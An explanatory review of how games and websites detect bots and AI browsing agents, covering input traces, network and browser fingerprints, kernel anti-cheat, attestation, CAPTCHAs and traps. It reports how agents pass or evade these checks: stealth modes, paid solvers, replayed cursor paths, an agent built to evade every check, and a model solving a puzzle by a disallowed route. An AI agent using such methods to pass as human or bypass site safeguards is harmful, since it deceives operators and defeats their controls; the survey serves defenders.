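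The claim that two features suffice is somewhat overstated, because every combination also included seven yes-or-no features, such as whether the session contained any typing or scrolling. The human CAPTCHA sessions contained neither. In a separate test, the researchers removed the yes-or-no features and all typing and scrolling measures. The nine remaining measures, mostly of mouse movement and clicks, still identified every agent, so the difference in tasks does not explain the whole result.

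The search also produced a misleading score. A detector that used only the straightness of the cursor's path labeled every session as an agent. It therefore detected 100% of agents, but its precision was 33% because only a third of the test sessions were agents.

### Replayed human movements

Choudhary and colleagues then tested five levels of imitation: none, simple rules, generated cursor paths, generated paths with human-like timing, and replayed recordings of real people's cursor movements. The detector flagged all 2,299 sessions, and repeating the training ten times made no difference. The 1,025 sessions without imitation include some that the detector had trained on, so the other 1,274 are better evidence.

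Replay did not help because the detector relied on an artefact of automation. A physical mouse produces a dense stream of positions as it moves to a button, and a scroll wheel produces separate events. Whatever path the researchers supplied, Playwright did not produce either in the usual form, and its clicks arrived without the movement that normally comes first.

The page may not have received all of the imitation. The replayed sessions were supposed to have human click durations, yet one of the successful pairs of features relied on variation in click duration. That feature should have been much less useful if the page had recorded human-like values, so the clicks probably kept the timing of the control software. The experiment is good evidence that a human cursor path does not disguise an agent that works through this software, but much weaker evidence about input that resembles a person's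 in every recorded respect. The researchers expect that agents sending input by another route would probably escape their detector.

The researchers had first expected to detect agents by their timing, because an agent has to wait while its language model processes the page and then acts in a quick burst. They designed four features to capture this pattern: the variation in the gaps between actions, the share of long gaps, the share of short gaps, and the time before the first action. The detector still caught every agent after they removed all four.

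### Traces of the software, the hand and the decision

These results are easier to compare if one separates three kinds of evidence in an input record:

- Traces of the software come from the program that sends the events. Glider's timers, Skyvern's gap of 10 milliseconds and a click with no movement before it are examples.
- Traces of the hand come from a human body. They include overlapping key presses, curved pointer paths, faster diagonal movements and the irregular timing of ordinary typing.
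- Traces of the decision come from whoever or whatever chooses the next action. They include the order of pages, the links chosen, the pauses before acting and the steps left out.

A single session can combine human input with a model's decisions, as when a survey participant asks a chatbot for an answer and types it in. Rilla and colleagues think records of typing, mouse movement and switching between windows are especially useful for detecting this partial use, because they can show behaviour around the answer that the text does not reveal. The absence of human typing or mouse movement is weaker evidence of automation than its presence is of a person, because someone on a phone has no mouse and someone with a password manager may fill in a login form without typing.

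Most of the near-perfect scores in 2026 seem to come from detecting traces of the software, helped by the absence of human hand movements. Agents may still leave traces of their decisions, but when one signal is strong enough to identify every agent, a search for the smallest set of features will discard the other signals even if they carry information. To study decisions, researchers need to hold the software constant.

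In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) ran 14 language models through the same control software on question-answering tasks on Wikipedia and shopping tasks on Amazon, then tried to identify each model from the events that the pages could record. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time. The F1 score was 0.96 for the most recognisable model on one set of tasks and 0.45 for the least recognisable on another. The detector built by Choudhary and colleagues did not need information about pauses, but here timing was the most informative part of the record, especially how long a model waited before its first action and how much its pauses varied.

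Random delays between actions sharply reduced the classifier's accuracy, but retraining it on delayed sessions restored most of the loss. The retrained classifier relied more on what the models did, such as where they clicked and how often they clicked on links. This is fairly direct evidence that the models' decisions leave traces that don't depend on timing.

A classifier trained with one piece of control software did little better than guessing when the same models used another, although training on both together restored an F1 of 0.74 to 0.81. The software determines what a model can see and do, so it affects even the traces of the model's decisions. The study also included no people, so it shows that models differ from one another but not whether they all differ from humans in some common way, which a site's operators need to know to detect agents.

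### What better models and better tools remove

A better model does not by itself remove the traces left by the software it uses. If it calls the same tool to click a button, the page receives the same events. When Wang and colleagues told the agents to type their forum posts instead of pasting them, only Claude for Chrome changed its method. The model could choose a different tool but could not control how that tool pressed the keys, and both the key holds and the gaps between keys lasted less than a millisecond.

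Better tools can easily remove such traces, because many of them are fixed values or shortcuts in ordinary code. A developer might change them just to make an agent work on more websites, without trying to avoid detection. The differences in Skyvern's typing and between versions of Claude show that a site can't rely much on any particular pattern. Tools built to hide automation have less predictable effects. Fayolle and colleagues found that they often made agents easier to detect, since a poor disguise is itself unusual.

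A more capable model or a more reliable tool does not need to produce overlapping key presses or curved pointer paths. Choudhary and colleagues assume that people average 180 milliseconds between keys, so typing a 500-character forum post would take a minute and a half, while pasting it takes almost no time. Agents built for speed will therefore probably continue to lack these traces, and only someone who sets out to imitate people has a reason to add them. Rilla and colleagues judged in 2025 that human motor patterns were harder for agents to reproduce than human text, but they also noted that newer models were already adding small variations to their mouse movements. None of these studies tested an agent that convincingly imitated all of a person's mouse and keyboard input, so it is still unknown how hard such an agent would be to detect.

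A better model directly changes the traces of its decisions. It may take fewer wrong turns, or stop skipping the last page of a task. That need not make it more human, since a person shopping for a kettle also gets distracted, compares things twice and gives up. Among the 14 models that Lugoloobi and colleagues tested, the more capable ones were not consistently harder to recognise. The pauses are a less reliable sign because they depend partly on how fast the model runs. Faster hardware could shorten them without any change to the model, and the researchers did not vary the type of processor or the location of the servers.

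Decisions also take longer to observe than a click with no preceding pointer movement, which is visible the first time it happens. Averaged over the four sets of tasks, the F1 score for identifying the model was 0.27 after ten events, 0.56 after fifty and 0.72 after a hundred.

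## Inspecting the user's machine, browser and connection

A detector that reads mouse and keyboard input has to wait for the visitor to do something. The connection provides evidence sooner, because programs differ in how they contact a server. Game companies can also inspect the player's computer, including the drivers that load with Windows, whereas a website is limited to what the browser sends it.

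### Packet timing in Ragnarok Online

One early detector needed only the times at which packets travelled between player and server. Chen, Jiang and colleagues, in *Identifying MMORPG Bots*, recorded 206 hours of the role-playing game Ragnarok Online, for a study first published in 2006 and extended in 2009. Four people played for about 20 of those hours. Two bots, Kore and DreamRO, played for the rest, and both used home-made clients. Their traffic differed from the players' in several ways:

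- Reaction time: DreamRO often sent a command within 10 milliseconds of receiving a packet. Kore waited longer, but its delays clustered at regular intervals, which suggests a timer.
- Burstiness: the bots' traffic was smoothest over periods of about 0.5 to 2 seconds, roughly the time a bot program takes to go once round its main loop. Most of the human traffic had no such dip.
- Lag: people slowed down when the network was slow, while the bots usually did not.

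The researchers measured burstiness by counting the packets in successive windows of length t and dividing the variance of the counts by their mean: I(t) = Var(N) / E(N), where N is the count in one window. Suppose a bot sends two packets together once a second. Half-second windows alternate between 2 and 0 packets, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, so the index is 1. One-second windows always contain 2 packets, so the variance and the index are both 0. The length of the bot's loop is therefore the window length at which the index dips.

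A detector that required both suspicious reaction times and suspicious burstiness was right 90% of the time on blocks of 10,000 packets, and it never mistook a person for a bot. A detector that required only one of the two missed fewer than 1% of the bots. The lack of false positives is weak evidence, because the human recordings contain only enough packets for about 50 blocks of that size, and two of the four players were researchers on the study. In simulations, simple random delays did not defeat the burstiness test, but a more irregular kind of delay defeated it while making the bot take about four times as long to do the same work.

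The method lost most of its value when bots began to drive the official client, because the same program then sent the packets whether a person or a bot was playing. Mitterhofer, Platzer and colleagues gave this reason in *Server-side Bot Detection in Massive Multiplayer Online Games* in 2009, and added that newer clients queued commands in a way that changed packet timing. Gianvecchio and colleagues also judged the method ineffective against that year's bots. Both groups made these claims while reviewing earlier work, and some regularity may well have survived, since Glider's timers were still visible in its key presses.

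### Blizzard's Warden

Companies could still search for the bot program itself. Blizzard's scanner, Warden, came with World of Warcraft and reported suspicious programs to the company. Schneier's *Blizzard Entertainment Uses Spyware to Verify EULA Compliance* reproduces a 2005 analysis by the security researcher Greg Hoglund, who disassembled Warden and found that it ran about every 15 seconds.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, called Warden spyware. Hoglund had reported that Warden opened every running program and read email addresses, the URLs of open web pages and the names of other programs. *Warcraft game maker in spying row*, a BBC report, also cites his warning that the titles of open windows could contain payment card details. Blizzard replied that critics were spreading misinformation. EFF objected that players had only Blizzard's word that the company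 did nothing with the data it gathered.

Players gave up this privacy for fairly limited protection. Mitterhofer and colleagues point out that Warden could detect only previously identified programs, so it always lagged behind the bot makers. It also ran on a computer that the bot's operator controlled, so Blizzard could not fully trust its reports.

### Anti-cheat drivers

The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory and devices for every other program. A cheat that runs in the kernel can hide from an ordinary scanner, because the scanner relies on the kernel to read memory. Several game companies therefore install a driver that runs in the kernel too.

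Riot Games, which makes the shooting game Valorant and the strategy game League of Legends, goes further than most. The driver for its anti-cheat system, Vanguard, normally starts when Windows does. Riot's anti-cheat specialist Phillip Koskinas explains that otherwise a cheat could load first and remove its traces before the game started (Koskinas, in *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space*).

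Figures from Riot Games suggest that inspecting the user's machine works fairly well. The company reported in 2024 that, after it brought its Vanguard anti-cheat software to League of Legends, the share of ranked games with a scripter fell below 1% for the first time in nearly four years. (A scripter uses a program to automate part of the play, and ranked games count towards a player's competitive standing.) A better detector would normally find more cheating, so the fall is probably real.

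Vanguard depends heavily on regular updates to limit cheating in Valorant. When Riot paused updates over the 2024 year-end holidays, cheating rose until about 10% of ranked games in Brazil had a cheater. Koskinas reports in *Vanguard hits new ‘Bans-Per-Second’ record* that the global rate fell back below 1% once updates resumed. The median cheater in 2024 completed six games before being banned.

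By June 2026, according to Koskinas, 0.7% of ranked PC matches in the two games had a cheater. If each of those matches had one cheater among ten players, cheaters filled about 1 in 1,400 player slots. The 0.7% figure apparently counts only cheaters Riot eventually banned, so the true rate must be somewhat higher.

Other publishers' numbers are harder to interpret. Electronic Arts' system, Javelin, blocked 439,945 attempts to cheat or tamper with Battlefield 6 in September 2026 (Kicevski, *Battlefield 6 Javelin Anti-Cheat Blocked 439,945 Cheat Attempts in September*, 2026) and 265,550 attempts in its first week in Apex Legends (Kicevski, *Apex Legends' Javelin Anticheat Stopped 265,550 Cheat Attempts in Its First Week*, 2026). One person can make many attempts, so neither number is a count of cheaters. GamesRadar+'s *Call of Duty* reports that Activision's Ricochet had banned over 263,000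 cheaters so far in 2026. None of these numbers shows how many cheaters got through, so a larger number could mean better detection or more cheating.

Some cheats now operate beyond the driver's reach. One kind uses separate hardware to read the game's memory, and a full setup can cost more than $1,000. Another, the pixelbot, reads the screen and aims or fires for the player. In December 2025 Riot disclosed a flaw in many modern motherboards that could let hardware cheats act before Windows loads. It then began requiring some players to update their firmware, according to Sheep Esports' *VALORANT*. In May 2026 accounts connected with cheating complained that a Vanguard update had made some of their devices unusable, Sheep Esports (2026) reports.

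AI coding tools have made lists of known cheats less useful. Koskinas reports that Riot now finds more cheat programs than ever, many of them unique to one user. Riot therefore focuses on the methods cheats use to enter the kernel, which change less often than the cheats themselves.

### Objections to kernel access

The privacy objection to Warden applies more strongly to a driver that can read almost anything on the computer and runs even when the player isn't playing. Such a driver is also a security risk because it could have an exploitable flaw, like the hundreds of properly signed drivers that Koskinas says cheat makers can exploit. Cimpanu reported in *Risky Bulletin* (2026) that makers of security products have begun to move their products out of the Windows kernel.

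Riot replies that a program outside the kernel cannot detect a cheat inside it. Koskinas also says that Vanguard's check at startup uses a list stored on the player's computer and doesn't contact a server. That partly answers the privacy objection, but players still have to trust Riot's description of its own software.

On 25 June 2026 Riot partly addressed its critics' objections by letting players whose computers have certain security features run the driver only while the game is open. Таран reports the change in *Riot Games' Vanguard Anti-Cheat Can Now Be Enabled Only While Playing* (2026). About 35% of players already qualified, and only about 3% lacked the necessary hardware. Most of the others would have to change settings, some of which are in menus that Koskinas admits can be incomprehensible.

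Anti-cheat drivers also shut out people who aren't cheating. In *『Apex Legends』『VRChat』が突然起動しなくなった日*, Koyama (2026) describes a computer on which Apex Legends and the social platform VRChat stopped starting because another anti-cheat system, Easy Anti-Cheat, rejected an old driver left behind by a manufacturer that no longer made gaming products. The investigation took two months. In *Anti-cheat je nejlepší zeď, jakou kdy někdo kolem Windows postavil*, Homola (2026) reports that the Steam Machine, a gaming computer that Valve began selling in June 2026, cannot run Battlefield, Valorant or Call of Duty because of their kernel anti-cheat. Homola argues that game studios have in effect kept players on Windows.

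### What a website can see

A web page cannot list the programs on a visitor's computer. It can collect information at several stages of a visit:

- The network address shows which provider the visitor uses, and often whether the connection comes from a home or a data centre.
- The TLS handshake sets up the encrypted connection. In its first message, the browser lists the encryption methods and extensions it supports. These lists differ between programs and versions, and a site can condense them into a short code called a JA4 fingerprint.
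- Request headers state the browser, its version and usually the user's preferred languages.
- Browser properties, which a page reads with JavaScript, include the screen size, the number of processor cores and a property called navigator.webdriver, which many automation tools set to "true".

A program can change some of these values, so a site can also check whether they are consistent. Kang and colleagues found that in 93% of requests from the agent AutoGen, the headers contained conflicting information about which browser was sending them.

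Checks of this kind are common. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) visited the home pages of the 10,000 most popular websites with four browser set-ups controlled by Playwright. Of the sites they could scan, 34% read navigator.webdriver, and 46% looked for at least one signal whose only legitimate use is detecting automation. Far fewer sites blocked the visits. Headless Chromium, which runs without a visible window, was blocked on 15.2% of sites, compared with 7.2% for Chromium with a window and 6.8% for Firefox in either mode.

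Much of the blocking relied on very simple evidence. Headless Chromium's request headers identify it as headless, and these headers alone accounted for the block on 75% of the sites that blocked only this set-up. An agent in a normal browser window would not trigger such a rule. The block rates probably overstate what a home user's agent would meet, since Gundelach and colleagues connected from data centres. But they counted only explicit refusals and could not observe checks that ran on a site's own servers.

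### Six agents against layered defences

Fayolle and colleagues tested whether stronger defences would stop AI agents. In January and February 2026, they sent six agents to copies of a website with different protections. To succeed, an agent had to fill in a form and include a code that the page generated for that visit.

Two of the sites combined several defences. Both had a robots.txt file containing a request that bots stay away, and a filter for known bot names. The first added a CAPTCHA from the company Prosopo and Anubis, a program that makes each browser solve a small computing problem. The second added Cloudflare's free bot controls and Turnstile, its largely invisible alternative to a CAPTCHA.

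| Agent | Prosopo and Anubis | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Passed | Passed |
| Claude for Chrome | Passed with one of two models | Passed |
| ChatGPT Agent | Passed | Blocked |
| Skyvern | Blocked | Passed |
| Browser Use | Blocked | Passed in some set-ups |
| Crawl4AI | Blocked | Passed in one of three modes |

OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome passed every defence in the study when they used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model. With Opus 4.5, Claude for Chrome found the right part of the Prosopo CAPTCHA but failed to click it. A later version could easily correct this clicking error.

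The Cloudflare results depend partly on the network the researchers used. Cloudflare's free bot controls let through even cURL, a simple download program whose requests include its name, apparently because the requests came from a university network with a good reputation. The same agents might be blocked more often if they ran from a data centre.

All six agents were nevertheless distinguishable from the human visits and from one another. The classifier that Fayolle and colleagues trained owed its near-perfect accuracy to a combination of evidence:

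| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| TLS handshake | 45.4% |
| Network address and provider | 59.6% |
| Handshake and network | 80.6% |
| Browser fingerprint, including headers | 93.1% |
| Everything | 99.3% |

The handshake did poorly at identifying agents, for much the same reason that packet timing had failed in games. An agent on the user's machine often drives ordinary Chrome, so it produces Chrome's handshake. Agents in a data centre were easier to identify. ChatGPT Agent, for instance, had a handshake and a screen size that no other visitor shared, and its browser reported 13 processor cores.

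The browser results are less certain to carry over to other sites. Claude for Chrome ran on the same laptops and the same version of Chrome as some of the human visits, so the differences between them probably came from settings or window size, which also vary among ordinary users. Wang and colleagues found that browser fingerprints were of limited use when several agents had the same one.

Concealment sometimes backfired. Crawl4AI and Browser Use both passed Google's reCAPTCHA v3 with their default settings and failed it in stealth mode. Crawl4AI's stealth mode reported an older browser version that contradicted other information from the same browser. Browser Use's stealth mode sent its traffic through data centres, and 98% of its visits came from addresses with a record of abuse. But another of Crawl4AI's concealment modes got past the Cloudflare combination that had blocked the default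 version.

These results are consistent with each other. This classifier, like the one that Wang and colleagues compared with Cloudflare, was trained on the agents it had to recognise. A commercial defence has to classify visitors it has never seen, and wrongly blocking a customer costs the site money.

### Naming a particular agent

A site that wants to admit some agents and refuse others has to know which agent is visiting. Kang and colleagues added three traditional crawlers to their comparison of agents and people, and could easily identify the crawlers from their handshakes or headers. But Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had almost identical network fingerprints, and the researchers could not correctly identify a single Gemini session from either the handshake or the headers. They could reliably tell the three agents apart only by their behaviour on the page.

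Kang and colleagues suggest that the three models may share infrastructure. A simpler explanation is that the researchers ran all three in the same kind of headless browser. If so, the network fingerprint reflects the test set-up more than the agents, and a customer who ran Claude in another browser would have a different fingerprint.

The results for humans have a similar problem. To protect participants' privacy, the researchers had them use a researcher's laptop. The classifier recognised people from the handshake with an F1 of 0.966, but it may largely have learned to recognise that laptop. When the researchers removed features that could reveal the source of a connection, the score fell to 0.836. People on thousands of different devices would probably be harder to recognise.

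Early identification was also fairly weak. After three requests, all the evidence together gave an average F1 of just over 0.6, which is too low to justify blocking anyone. Kang and colleagues propose a harmless entry page, so that a site can gather more evidence before it serves anything valuable. Even when the identification is correct, the site learns only which product the agent is, not who sent it or why.

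### Where the comparison with games fails

A game company can require players to install a driver. Players expect to install software, and many will accept an intrusive program to keep playing a game they have played for years. A person who follows a search result to a shop has no such commitment and would go to another shop. An open website also has to serve phones, old computers and unusual browsers. Even game companies lose customers by being strict about this, as the Steam Machine shows.

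Games and websites also differ in who makes the software on the user's side. Riot writes both the game client and the driver that protects it. A website depends on another company's browser, and with Atlas or Comet that company also makes the agent. A site can refuse browsers that do not run its scripts, much as a game can refuse clients that do not report their input, but the site has no independent way to inspect the machine.

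### Device attestation

Device attestation lets a server check a computer's condition without searching through its files. It works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in a security chip. Other software on the computer can ask the chip to use the key but cannot read it.
2. As the computer starts, it calculates a hash of each important piece of software, a short code that changes if the software changes. The chip adds each one to a running total: new value = hash(old value, hash of the new item). Software can extend this record but cannot remove an item from it.
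3. A server sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with its current value. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old answer.
4. The server checks the signature and compares the value with what it would expect from approved software.

Riot's new option for Vanguard relies on this method. A recent version of Windows records every driver loaded since startup, so Vanguard can check the list later instead of watching from the beginning. According to Koskinas, the list contains only the drivers' names and hashes, which is far less than Warden read. Cimpanu reports that another new Windows feature will let applications refuse to run on insecure systems.

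A valid answer is good evidence of a genuine device running approved software, but not of a person at the keyboard. Some pixelbots use separate hardware to send their input, so Koskinas's description of Riot's checks as a "proof-of-life" layer overstates what they can do. A browsing agent in an unmodified copy of Chrome would also pass, because Chrome is approved software and the agent has not altered the device.

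Attestation can still make abuse more expensive, because a cheater has to replace a chip if a company bans its key. Some separate security chips cost only about $5 to replace, so Riot requires accounts that look automated or otherwise suspicious to use one built into the processor. Koskinas says that most cheaters abandon the account when they face this requirement. The same approach could limit an operator who runs hundreds of fake devices, but it would do little about one customer with one agent.

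Google engineers proposed a version for the web, called Web Environment Integrity, in 2023. It would have let a site ask for a signed statement about the visitor's device and software. Critics, including the browser maker Mozilla, objected that sites could use it to exclude less common browsers and operating systems, and Google dropped the proposal that November. Fayolle and colleagues expect that future defences may rely more on two narrower schemes that remain, Private Access Tokens and Private State Tokens. These let a browser show that another party has judged it trustworthy, without revealing who the user is. A customer's own phone could receive such a token whether the customer or an agent was using it.

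## Setting tests and traps

A game or website can look for evidence of a program by watching input or inspecting the browser. It can also prompt that evidence by setting a task that is easy for people and hard for programs, or by leaving bait that only a program would take.

### CAPTCHAs in games

A CAPTCHA relies on people being better than programs at some task, which may not last. *Preventing Bots from Playing Online Games* (Golle and Ducheneaut, 2005) points out that nobody can prove a program will never pass a CAPTCHA.

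They distinguished human presence, where a person supplies some of the input, from human play, where a person supplies all of it. A CAPTCHA can show only presence, and only at the moment of the test, so a person can pass it and then hand over to a bot, which is what worried Gianvecchio and colleagues. Checking for presence still has some value, because a poker bot that needs a person to watch over it is much less useful to someone who wants to run fifty of them.

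Repeating the test during play would catch a person who passes it and then hands over to a bot, but even a puzzle that takes a few seconds interrupts a fast game and spoils the illusion of a role-playing one. Golle and Ducheneaut also expected repetition to make cheating cheaper. A bot operator can forward each puzzle to a paid worker. Setting this up costs too much for a single email account, but very little per puzzle when a game sends hundreds.

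### Tests built into play and hardware

Golle and Ducheneaut suggested disguising the test as part of the game. A character might need a licence to hunt, and the exam would ask the player to identify an animal in a picture. A milder version moves valuable items around at random, so that a bot on a fixed route finds nothing. They admitted that random placement would not stop a determined programmer. It would hinder a program that can read the screen and choose its own route even less.

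They also proposed treating ordinary play as the test. Bots in 2005 could earn gold as well as a person but could not hold a conversation, so a game could measure how its players talked to each other. Language models have since removed most of that difference. Their proposal to use a behavioural model as a first filter, and test only the accounts it flags as suspicious, has held up better. Google's reCAPTCHA v2 works in much the same way, showing a picture puzzle only to visitors it cannot confidently classify.

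Their strongest proposal was a sealed joystick that signs its output and erases its secret key if anyone opens it. To send input through such a joystick, a program would need a machine to move the stick. Keyboards are more expensive to seal, so the same two researchers designed a separate token, described in their patent application, *Physical Token for Supporting Verification of Human Presence in an Online Environment* (Ducheneaut and Golle, 2007). According to PatentAlert's summary, the token displays instructions for a physical action and, once the user has performed it, shows a response to the server's challenge.

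The joystick comes closest to testing whether a human is playing, but every player would need one. It also tests the player's hand movements, not who chooses the target. *Shoot the Honey, Cloak the Player* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a prototype that uses a computer to find targets and electrical stimulation to move the player's muscles. The joystick would record a human hand even though a program had chosen the target.

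Most people now carry a physical token, their phone. In *Enabling a safe agentic web with reCAPTCHA*, Google's Zhen and Hamilton (2025) describe a test that asks the user to scan a QR code with a phone. They expect this to be too expensive for attackers to pass at scale, which is plausible, since thousands of phones cost far more than thousands of browser sessions. But a customer can scan the code and then let an agent carry on, so the test still shows only that a person was present, not that the person is the one using the site. It also excludes anyone without a suitable phone.

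### How well AI agents solve CAPTCHAs

Programs could solve many kinds of CAPTCHA long before browsing agents existed. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that read distorted text more than 94% of the time, and another that solved 70% of reCAPTCHA's image puzzles. Each attack needed a model trained for its kind of puzzle. General-purpose agents were still poor at newer, interactive puzzles in May 2025. On the 20 types in *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), people succeeded 93.3% of the time and every agent did far worse. One model solved 5% of the puzzles and cost $94.60 to test.

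A year later the best model had nearly reached that level on a different set of puzzles. Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, gave eight models ten types of puzzle, including sliders, jigsaws and icons to click in order. Each model saw the page, clicked or dragged, saw the result and continued until it submitted an answer or ran out of time. These were the four best on the basic puzzles:

| Model | Basic puzzles | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Answer and actions both checked |
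|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 11.3% |

Distorted text no longer works as a test, since four of the eight models read every example correctly. Clicking icons in order was much harder, and even Claude succeeded only 55.5% of the time. Small differences in these results probably mean little. GPT-5.4, for example, solved 68.5% of the sliders on a clean page and 100% on a cluttered one, although clutter should not make a slider easier.

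The harder puzzles may not stay hard for long. Models in the middle of the ranking often recognised the right target but clicked or dragged imprecisely, which is easier to fix than failing to understand the puzzle. These models also date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so newer ones probably do better.

In the last column, an answer counted only if the model also solved the puzzle in the expected way, for example with a continuous drag. This check applied to eight of the ten puzzle types, on which Claude had scored 88.0% without it. On one of them, restoring a scrambled picture, Claude's score fell from 96.5% to zero, which suggests that it reached the answer by a route the rules did not allow. The stricter version combines a CAPTCHA with input monitoring, and a site could use it only if people passed far more often than the models did. A person who solves a puzzle with the keyboard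 could fail because they produce no drag.

Tests on live services gave more mixed results. Ousat and colleagues had agents try to log in to pages protected by commercial products, 20 times for each product. The company-hosted versions of Browser Use and Skyvern, which have their own CAPTCHA-solving systems, could get past reCAPTCHA v2 and hCaptcha, although some hCaptcha puzzles still stopped them. Manus never succeeded. Perplexity's Comet refused to submit the login forms because doing so might bypass authentication. A refusal looks the same as a failure to the site, so a CAPTCHA may be most reliable at stopping agents whose makers want them to stop.

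A failed CAPTCHA is now weak evidence that a visitor is a program. If a site had 100 agents among 30,000 visitors, and people passed 93.3% of the time and agents 90%, about 2,000 people and 10 agents would fail. Only one failure in 200 would come from an agent. If everyone who failed tried again, and the attempts were independent, about 134 people and one agent would fail twice. The two pass rates come from different sets of puzzles, and a real site would see different rates. But a site can't solve the problem simply by making its puzzles harder, because harder puzzles also stop more people, who outnumber agents 299 to 1 in this example.

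### Paid solvers

An operator whose program can't solve a CAPTCHA can pay a commercial service to do it. Ousat and colleagues tested seven of these services, which use human workers, AI models or both. They made 100 attempts with each service on every type of CAPTCHA it offered to solve, and checked each result with the company that made the CAPTCHA.

| Test | Services offering it | Success rate | Median time |
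|---|---|---|---|
| hCaptcha, easy | 2 | 100% | 55 seconds |
| hCaptcha, hard | 2 | 58% and 100% | 93 seconds |
| reCAPTCHA v2, checkbox | 7 | 100% | 49 seconds |
| reCAPTCHA v2, invisible | 7 | 100% | 53 seconds |
| Turnstile, checkbox | 6 | 100% | 14 seconds |
| Turnstile, invisible | 6 | 100% | 17 seconds |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 7 | 0% to 63% | 18 seconds |

Some services answered in under ten seconds, which Ousat and colleagues regard as a sign of automation. Others took a minute or more, which would fit a person or a real browser doing the work. All of them charged between $0.10 and $5.00 per 1,000 solutions. Zhen and Hamilton give the example of a scalper who sends 10,000 agents to buy up a new product. At these prices, the scalper would pay at most $50 to solve one CAPTCHA for each agent. If 10,000 genuine customers each spent ten seconds on the same puzzle, they would lose nearly 28 hours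 in total.

The services did much worse on reCAPTCHA v3, which has no puzzle to forward. It scores each visit from 0 to 1 in the background, and Ousat and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as a pass. Only one service passed more than half the time, and the average pass rate was 23%. Of the 35,786 sites on which the researchers found at least one of the four products, 67% already used reCAPTCHA v3.

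In these experiments, agents passed or failed reCAPTCHA v3, which has no puzzle, largely according to the history attached to the browser and its account. The score is therefore not a test of being human. If it treats people the same way, it will disadvantage those who have a new computer or regularly delete cookies.

### Disabled users

Ousat and colleagues note that friction at this step measurably drives users away. The burden is heavier for disabled people. Someone who is blind can't solve a picture puzzle, and someone with a tremor may know where the slider should go and still miss. Many sites offer an audio version, but it doesn't help a person who is deafblind. Audio versions also weaken the defence, since ordinary speech-recognition software has solved them.

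AI agents could help some of these users, and *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) lists accessibility tools among their uses. It also reports that many site operators cannot tell useful agents from harmful traffic, so they respond to any suspected automation with CAPTCHAs or block it outright. A blind customer who uses an agent because a page is inaccessible may therefore face an image CAPTCHA.

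### Proof of work and proof of being an agent

Anubis, one of the defences that Fayolle and colleagues tested, uses proof of work. The site sends a random string, and the browser looks for a number that, combined with the string, gives a hash beginning with d zero bits. The browser can't predict which numbers will work, so it has to keep guessing. This takes about 2^d attempts on average, while the site can check the answer by computing a single hash.

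A proof-of-work calculation tests whether a visitor can run code and is willing to spend processor time, but not whether the visitor is a person. A person simply waits while the browser does the calculation, and an AI agent using a normal browser passes the same way. An extra second hardly matters in a task that takes three minutes. Proof of work is more useful against crude scrapers that don't run page scripts and against anyone who fetches enormous numbers of pages.

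Even there, the cost is modest. If d is 20, the browser needs about a million attempts. Suppose a laptop makes a million attempts a second and an old phone makes 100,000. The laptop's owner then waits about one second and the phone's owner about ten. A scraper that solves a new problem for each of a million pages needs about 290 hours on the laptop's processor, which would cost about $6 at an assumed two cents an hour. Solving a million CAPTCHAs would cost between $100 and $5,000 at the prices Ousat and colleagues found. Raising d by one doubles the scraper's bill, but it also doubles the phone owner's wait.

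A site that welcomes agents might still want a test that they can pass but simple scripts that send junk can't. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) proposes challenges of this kind, which eight language models answered correctly 96.5% of the time. Each challenge used an average of 1,647 tokens, the words or parts of words that a model processes. A spammer could forward the challenge to a language model, much as bot operators forward CAPTCHAs to people. Passing the test would then show only that someone had paid for the model's time, but that expense may be enough to discourage bulk spam.

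A CAPTCHA that agents can pass may also reveal which agent is answering. *CAPTA* (2026) describes how to choose questions and answer options so that the responses help identify the language model behind an agent. The paper presents this as a risk to the agent's operator, because the check looks like an ordinary part of using the site.

### Forms that change as the visitor fills them in

A site can measure how visitors respond to a task without making the task difficult. AgentShield, which Ali and colleagues published in October 2026 and will present at the 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, uses forms that reveal new fields as the visitor fills them in. It measures how long the visitor takes to react to a new field, how much they move the mouse, and how long they hold down each key.

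The reaction helps distinguish people from agents because they detect the new field in different ways. A person has to notice it, read the label and move a hand, while an agent can't detect it until its model next receives the page. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in the study took about 4.7 seconds to react. AgentShield flagged every session by agents with default settings in two sets of tests, one of 78 sessions and one of 61.

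The human baseline was only 11 sessions. Even if AgentShield flagged none of them, a detector that wrongly flags 24% of people would also flag none about one time in twenty. Eleven sessions also can't cover the range of human reactions. A browser that fills in addresses automatically may complete a new field immediately, while a screen-reader user may take much longer than five seconds to reach it. A shop would need to test hundreds of people, on phones as well as computers, before it could set a sensible limit.

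Agents' reaction times will probably also change as models get faster. Ali and colleagues tested agents told to behave like people, but left agents built to do so for future work. Nilforushan and colleagues have since built one that evaded every check they tested on their own benchmark, although the timing between its actions remained a possible clue.

### Decoys in games

Unlike a test, a trap requires no action from honest users, who ideally never notice it. It detects programs by their reaction to something that a person would not react to.

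In 2023, Valve set a trap for cheats that read information its strategy game Dota 2 hid from players. Once Valve understood how the cheats worked, it released a patch with a section of data that these cheats would read but normal play never would, according to CGMagazine's *Dota 2 ‘Honey Pot’ Trap Exposes & Bans 40K Cheaters*. It then permanently banned more than 40,000 accounts over a few weeks (Kerr, 2023, *Valve uses "honeypot" to catch and permanently ban 40,000 cheaters in Dota*).

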